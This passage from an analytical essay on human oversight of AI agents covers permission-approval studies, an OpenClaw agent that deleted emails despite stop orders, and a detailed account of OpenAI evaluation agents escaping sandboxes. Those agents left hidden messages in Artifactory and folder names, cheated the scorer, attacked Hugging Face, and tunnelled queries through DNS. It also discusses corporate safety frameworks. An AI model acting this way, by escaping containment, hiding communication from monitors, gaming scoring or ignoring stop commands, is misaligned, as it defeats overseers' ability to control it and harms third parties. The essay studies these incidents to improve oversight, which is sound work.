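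Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these requirements. The students in Skitka's experiment knew the aid was less reliable than the gauges but followed it anyway. Article 14 would protect people better if regulators asked developers to plant errors and measure how many the overseers catch. The article doesn't explicitly require such a test, though a developer might need one to show that its oversight is effective.

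Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that writes software or tidies an inbox wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so for most agents the developer and the user still decide how much a person checks.

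### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people make that decision when using Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The agent can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Users could approve each action separately or let the agent proceed without asking.

In a study that Anthropic released in February 2026, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. After 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the study's interpretation that people stop reviewing every action and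 intervene only when they need to.

This could be a sensible change. Someone who has watched an agent for months may have learned which tasks it gets wrong, as Kahneman and Klein's nurses learned to recognise an infection. But the interruptions don't prove that experienced users are more vigilant. A new user can refuse an action at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some of the change may be people setting the product up as they wanted it, since the default settings required approval.

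A more worrying figure came in August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because it might be exactly right if 97% of the commands were harmless.

To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

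Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check by default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people might be more careful with a company's live database. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could account for some of the decline. Still, real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to catch even half of such commands.

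Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. This is understandable, because a programmer who has to answer a hundred questions a day, nearly all with an obvious answer, is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, which had to stay alert through long routine periods in case of a brief emergency.

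People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve a plan than a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of those plan rejections were probably about taste and not safety, since a programmer may just prefer another design, but they suggest that people read plans. An agent that asked about the plan, and then again before anything irreversible, might get better supervision from fewer questions. However, somebody, or some software, must decide in advance which actions count as irreversible.

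### The inbox that wouldn't stop deleting

An AI agent can get past both an approval rule and an order to stop, as Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, found out in February 2026. Ahmed (2026) recounts the case for Fortune in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to, and it began deleting emails anyway.

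A Meta AI safety researcher used her phone to send an OpenClaw agent several orders to stop, but it carried on. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She stopped it there by ending its processes directly. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

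Yue explained that her inbox was too big. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the conversation and whatever it is working on. When the emails reached that limit, the software summarized the earlier text and lost her instruction to wait for approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photograph at lower quality, which loses some detail each time.

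Yue's approval rule was therefore text that the agent might lose. Claude Code's permission requests don't depend on the agent's memory, because the surrounding software blocks an action until the user answers. People may still click through those requests. Yue had tested her instruction on a small practice inbox for weeks, and called it a rookie mistake to trust the agent with her real inbox. The practice inbox was never large enough to trigger the compression, so the tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

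The failed stop orders are harder to explain. An X user claimed that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) notes that Yue's screenshots show her typing "do not do that" and variations on a stop command, but never the word alone. The magazine found this strange enough to mention that the story might not be real. If the X user was right, OpenClaw had a working emergency stop that even an expert on AI safety didn't think to use, whereas the passengers at Davis station had a red button in front of them.

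At a technology conference the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford used the case to ask who is responsible when an agent goes wrong. She complained of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the algorithm. In Elish's crumple zone the operator gets the blame instead, but the company escapes it either way. Yue blamed herself, and many people online agreed. There was much less discussion of why a product that could delete hundreds of emails had no obvious stop button on the phone she was using to control it.

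A stop command that the agent must read and obey can fail for the same reason the agent did. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent obeying. Yue could do this because the computer was close enough to run to. Someone whose agent runs in a distant data centre needs a separate control that works from wherever they are, and needs to test it before they have to use it.

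## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: a warning seen and an evaluation left running

In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working at once in a test of their hacking abilities, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers. Summer Yue had been watching when her agent began deleting emails, and could run to the computer it was on, but OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. Its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Most of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

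### How the agents got out

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code, or flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and OpenAI intended it to work alone. But the agents could download software from an internal service called Artifactory, which had some internet access.

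OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left one another notes in Artifactory and exploited it to relay their requests to websites. Agents had first done both in May, while OpenAI was training several new research models. One of those models, which OpenAI never meant to release, later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

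### Late May: one team sees the message board

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI answers only one of the four questions to ask about any stop, the one about evidence. It doesn't identify the team or explain whether the team could have halted a training run, how it would have done so, or whom the team told.

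One team at OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) is less precise and concludes that OpenAI knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident in July were unaware of the message board, although others in the company knew about it. The team may have lacked the authority to stop the training, or it may have thought the matter was minor, but the record doesn't show which.

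The team may have been used to sandbox escapes. An anonymous employee told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. People who regularly patch escapes may come to see the next one as another repair job, much as NASA's managers came to see falling foam. However, one employee's remark is weak evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

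This warning may have mattered more than the later ones because the model was still learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including cheating that nobody catches. OpenAI later found that agents probed its infrastructure more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. If OpenAI had paused in May to close both channels, it might have ended up with a model less inclined to look for them. The pause might not have been enough, because OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of contacting one another came partly from training in which it had wanted them to collaborate.

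### 27 June: the evaluation continues

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation. They found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

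It isn't clear who decided to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the run could continue. OpenAI wrote only that the staff "advised" this, so somebody else may have made the final decision. OpenAI also doesn't mention any rule about how much evidence the decision required.

OpenAI says it found the administrator-level break-in only on 5 July, so the responders probably didn't know how much control the agents had. But they knew that agents that should have been isolated were communicating and moving around the network. The test was safe only if that couldn't happen, so continuing it looks like a mistake even given what they knew.

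In the responders' defence, agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a port sweep there isn't necessarily alarming. The responders may have seen many harmless alerts like it, and they didn't know what would happen two weeks later. OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, complains about that omission.

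A pause would probably have been cheap, since OpenAI paused a number of evaluations for about two days in early July. Suppose that a pause would have cost the company 1 million and a serious escape 50 million. By the formula from the first section, stopping was the better choice if the chance of a serious escape was above

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%.

The on-call staff would have needed to be about 98% sure that nothing serious would follow. They probably could not have been that sure, given what they had just found.

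Stopping that run wouldn't by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to new runs that started in July. But it would have given OpenAI an extra week to ask why its agents were talking to one another. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that these signals "should have" done so.

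### 7 July: the restart

The first interruption happened because the agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They then rebuilt it, removed the shared password that agents had been using, and blocked the route by which agents had become administrators. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board.

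Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI approved the restart that day, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and OpenAI had let them examine the incident. Neither they nor OpenAI name the person who approved the restart.

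The evidence for restarting was that OpenAI had closed the hole it knew about. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but it doesn't describe the tests. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. Later that day, agents built a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

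OpenAI had treated the problem as a flaw in Artifactory, when the larger problem was that its agents would keep looking for flaws. The people in charge had already paused evaluations and had the authority to keep them paused, but they didn't know about the message board. Responders had identified it on 27 June, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the news hadn't reached the people in charge eight days later. Arnold Aldrich likewise approved Challenger's launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

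### The attack, and who ended it

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

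The agents had their own stop rules, with messages such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These worked in some cases, but a veto was of little use when silence counted as consent and the other agents had little time to object. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusal didn't stop the others.

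OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, because they were unlikely to have all run out of computing budget at once. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention anyone deciding to stop them, so the shutdown may have been an accident. Hugging Face, the company under attack, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and as far as the record shows, its staff were the first people to deliberately stop the attack.

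### Ten days to finish stopping

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own network.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
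|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that hosts Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

This time the responders evidently could stop the evaluation, and they stopped it before anyone had connected it to Hugging Face. But it took them more than five and a half hours. OpenAI doesn't report when somebody first looked at the alert, so the responders may have seen it late or been slow to decide what to do.

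The agents had left ways to regain access, so ending the runs wasn't enough. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym again. It also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

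OpenAI then had to stop the model everywhere else. According to its technical report, all work with that family of models had been reported shut down, and the models locked away, by 23 July. But the report also says that OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model on 25 July, without explaining what was still running. On 29 July, staff shut down one more checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from the same family, which they had only just identified.

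Unlike a Toyota worker, who can see whether the line has stopped, OpenAI had to find out where copies of its model were running, and its first answer was incomplete. The company is now developing a tool that finds and halts evaluations by the type of work, agent or task, which suggests that it had no quick way to do this in July.

OpenAI also had no clear rule about who decides on restarting work. In its plan, the company promises to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause work and who approves its return. A company doesn't usually need to clarify rights that everyone already understands, so confusion about authority may well have contributed to the missed stops in May and June, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

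### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI limited it to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

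They needed that access because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on LessWrong, was independent in some respects. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts, and they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them to check whether the transcripts were missing much. They also put less weight than OpenAI's technical report did on the agents' search for ready-made answers. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version went too far in arguing that nobody could call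 the investigation independent in any sense, but had a point about incentives, since OpenAI could decline to invite investigators back if it disliked their findings.

METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This access would help explain the agents' behaviour. To explain why OpenAI left the evaluation running, investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and read the messages they sent that day.

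### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to cover its most capable models whenever they use tools during training or testing. When the software detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. Whoever receives the page may end the experiment immediately. The 30-minute limit described in the first section starts when the page arrives, so up to an hour may pass after detection before anyone has to pause the work.

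The rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. Under the rule, the responders would have had to pause the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the agents were doing what the alert suggested and so couldn't have called it false.

That assumes the alert would have counted as severe. In June, a network security tool flagged a port sweep, which may not have sounded like a breach of a critical boundary. Somebody still has to decide which alerts are serious enough to page someone, so the rule moves part of the judgment earlier. This is probably an improvement, since people can then make that choice calmly.

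OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of misconduct.

Agents can also do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials for the company's systems on their message board. A team that took the full 30 minutes to investigate would have been too late. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants software to handle the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

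The rule will cause needless pauses, because staff have to show conclusively that an alert is false. If most pauses are unnecessary, tired staff may start dismissing alerts after a quick look. OpenAI could check for this by planting a few violations, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's permission requests.

### 20 September: the automatic stop fails

Less than a month after OpenAI published its report, another research model got onto the internet. A training task asked it to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried to reach other search engines directly. The sandbox blocked these attempts but still allowed some use of DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The model hid questions inside these lookups, including a test question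 about the capital of France, and sent them to a public chatbot, which replied through the same channel.

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training* quotes an OpenAI incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case, a documented argument that the system was safe enough to run, also assumed that OpenAI's monitoring would detect a successful attempt to do so.

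The monitoring flagged the behaviour within about 15 minutes, and staff began examining the alert about three minutes later, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, an Israeli news report. But a mechanism that should have ended the run automatically didn't trigger, and the run continued until an employee stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the first alert. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same times and reports that the automatic shutdown failed.

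If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier. They may have lacked information and assumed that the automatic stop had worked. They may have been unsure whether they could end an important training run, or judged that a few questions to a chatbot were harmless. The alert may also not have been severe enough for the rule to apply. The public accounts don't show which explanation is correct. If staff were relying on the automatic stop, the case would support Scott Sagan's warning that a safety device can make people less careful.

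OpenAI still did much better than in June. It detected the escape in minutes, and an employee stopped the run the same day. The company then paused training of its most capable models, as the first section described, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also restricted DNS lookups at two layers, either of which should have blocked this escape by itself.

However, a second layer of blocking doesn't repair the automatic stop. OpenAI could test the stop by triggering it during an unimportant run, as building managers test fire alarms.

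## Safety frameworks and board committees at AI companies

The OpenAI employee who ended a training run by hand on 20 September could stop only that run. People much higher up decide whether to keep developing a model or to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework meant to settle part of that decision in advance. These frameworks resemble the monitoring plan of a clinical trial, except that each company also interprets its own framework and can rewrite it.

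### From a test score to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

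OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which can ask for a deeper investigation. The group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the group decides it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

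Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that could take over a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

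OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with chances to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

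These results are encouraging, but the framework doesn't specify how high a refusal rate must be. Staff choose a standard for each safeguard, and together the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch those requests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in the reasoning that the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade internal monitors. OpenAI released it anyway, because in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That may have been the right decision, but the framework has no formula for weighing better behaviour against weaker monitoring, so someone had to make a judgment.

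### What "halt" requires

OpenAI's framework is much less clear about when a halt ends than about when it begins. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" suitable for that level. Specifying a safeguard is easier than building one, and OpenAI could meet this condition before the safeguards were built. However, the framework separately requires effective safeguards during development, so OpenAI couldn't restart with nothing but a document.

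OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it paused internal work that didn't yet meet its stricter security standards and let the rest continue. This was probably consistent with the framework, which makes a halt mandatory only at the Critical level, because OpenAI hadn't yet concluded that Astra had reached that level. When it did reach that conclusion, it had already written stricter standards and had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, so the pause was mostly over before the requirement formally applied.

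OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became this dangerous. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update, and two weeks later it applied the 2025 definition to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were theoretical.

Some critics thought the halt should have come earlier. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who believed that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had. The founder of the Midas Project, another watchdog, agreed but acknowledged that the definition was vague. One half of it requires exploiting flaws "of all severity levels",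 and it wasn't clear that the agents had done so. The other half, about new kinds of attack, seems closer to what happened. OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the models had met the definition.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Before a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards against it working against its developers' intentions. OpenAI argued that this applied only to models that could also operate alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when describing the danger but not when listing the required safeguards, so the critics' reading seems more natural. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle what the words meant in either dispute.

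### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block anything, and the company states that it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. By contrast, after the Columbia accident NASA gave its technical authorities a separate chain of command and separate funding, so that a project's manager couldn't simply replace them or wait them out.

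The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. OpenAI's board can reverse any of these decisions and is the only check in the framework that doesn't depend on people the chief executive appointed.

Safety frameworks also depend on the people who carry out the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the company lost its specialist team shortly before it had to make its first Critical decision.

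Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. On paper, the chief executive could not weaken the policy alone, because the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

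The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on committees. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. The 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The first version, from 2024, gave the company more discretion over halting development. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or release, or take other precautions.

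Competition complicates all such promises. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do this only if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more careful than the other company. These limits are sensible, but a company could be more careful than its most careless rival and still be far from safe.

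### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it, together with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

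The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. In November 2025 the committee still had four members, including Kolter as chair and Nakasone.

The committee gained some outside backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, to OpenAI's plan to reorganise so that it could raise money more easily. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company but not on the company's board, though he could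 attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it received on AI safety. Delaware's attorney general added that the committee could halt a release even if the model had passed the company's thresholds.

That last power is valuable because it covers dangers nobody thought of when writing the framework. A clinical trial's monitoring committee can likewise raise a concern before the results cross a boundary, though it can usually only advise.

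Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the committee uses its authority. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak freely, but it also means that outsiders can't distinguish a committee that never objects from one that often objects and gets its way. The committee could publish the number of releases it delays each year without revealing much about any product.

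The committee also depends on what the company's leaders tell it. They brief it on safety tests for major releases, but the leaders who handled the Hugging Face incident didn't know about the agents' message board, so they couldn't have told the committee. Delaying a release wouldn't have prevented the break-in either, because one of the two models involved was never meant for release and the agents were still being tested. OpenAI has since widened the process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

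### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A board's authority also depends on what happens when the board uses it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this because it controlled the non-profit that controlled the company, and the investors had no vote.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire him and anyone who would follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. By the following Wednesday, Altman was back as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo remained on the board.

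The board had formal authority over the company but little practical authority, because nearly all the employees were willing to leave. It had also told employees and investors little beyond the fact that it had lost confidence in a popular chief executive, so it was asking them to trust it over someone they knew much better.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people sometimes suggest, because the board wasn't trying to stop a particular model. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal. But safety was still relevant, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

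Employees can accept a delayed release much more easily than a new leader, and many may welcome the extra time. A committee that postponed a model for a month and published its reasons would probably get its way. If it kept refusing to release a model that the company's income depended on, it might face the same threat as the board did in 2023. The staff's views can also change. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and its competitors signed a letter calling for a way to slow down AI development.

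### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic held back a model before it had a written policy for such decisions. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, decided not to release it because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. In TIME's 2024 article *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning*, Amodei said he suspected he had made the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

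In its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, Anthropic formalized this sort of judgment by pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Early versions also committed the company to pause training if necessary. Anthropic hoped competitors would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones.

In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed for testing. After nearly a week, team members concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025),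 which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The staff knew from Anthropic's policy what danger to look for and what to do if they found it, but they still had to raise the alarm, and Amodei had to accept a delay that he called painful.

That stop was a small burden, because a week of tests settled the question. A company that found a real danger before it had a safeguard ready might have to wait for months or years. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Under the new version, a pause depends on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an imagined scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix that requires a company with a lead to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until there is a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or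 the company loses its lead.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

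Holding Claude back in 2022 didn't prevent a race, which supports Anthropic's argument. But the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did. If every company will stop only when it is safely ahead, nobody stops in a close race, although all of them might prefer to. Chris Painter of METR worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let the danger rise gradually, without any single moment that would alarm people. NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings in a similarly gradual way.

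The size of a lead is also hard to measure, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. A company under pressure to continue has a reason to assume its competitors are close behind. Amodei has said that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even an honest estimate would usually allow only a short pause. If Anthropic were two months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about two-thirds of its lead.

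In the hypothetical LessWrong scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead and strong evidence that its next model is unsafe, but stopping would cost it perhaps $2 billion a day in market value. The author expects the company to look for the cheapest fix that would let it continue. This is a guess, but a plausible one.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August doesn't name the person who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities were advancing faster than its safety work.

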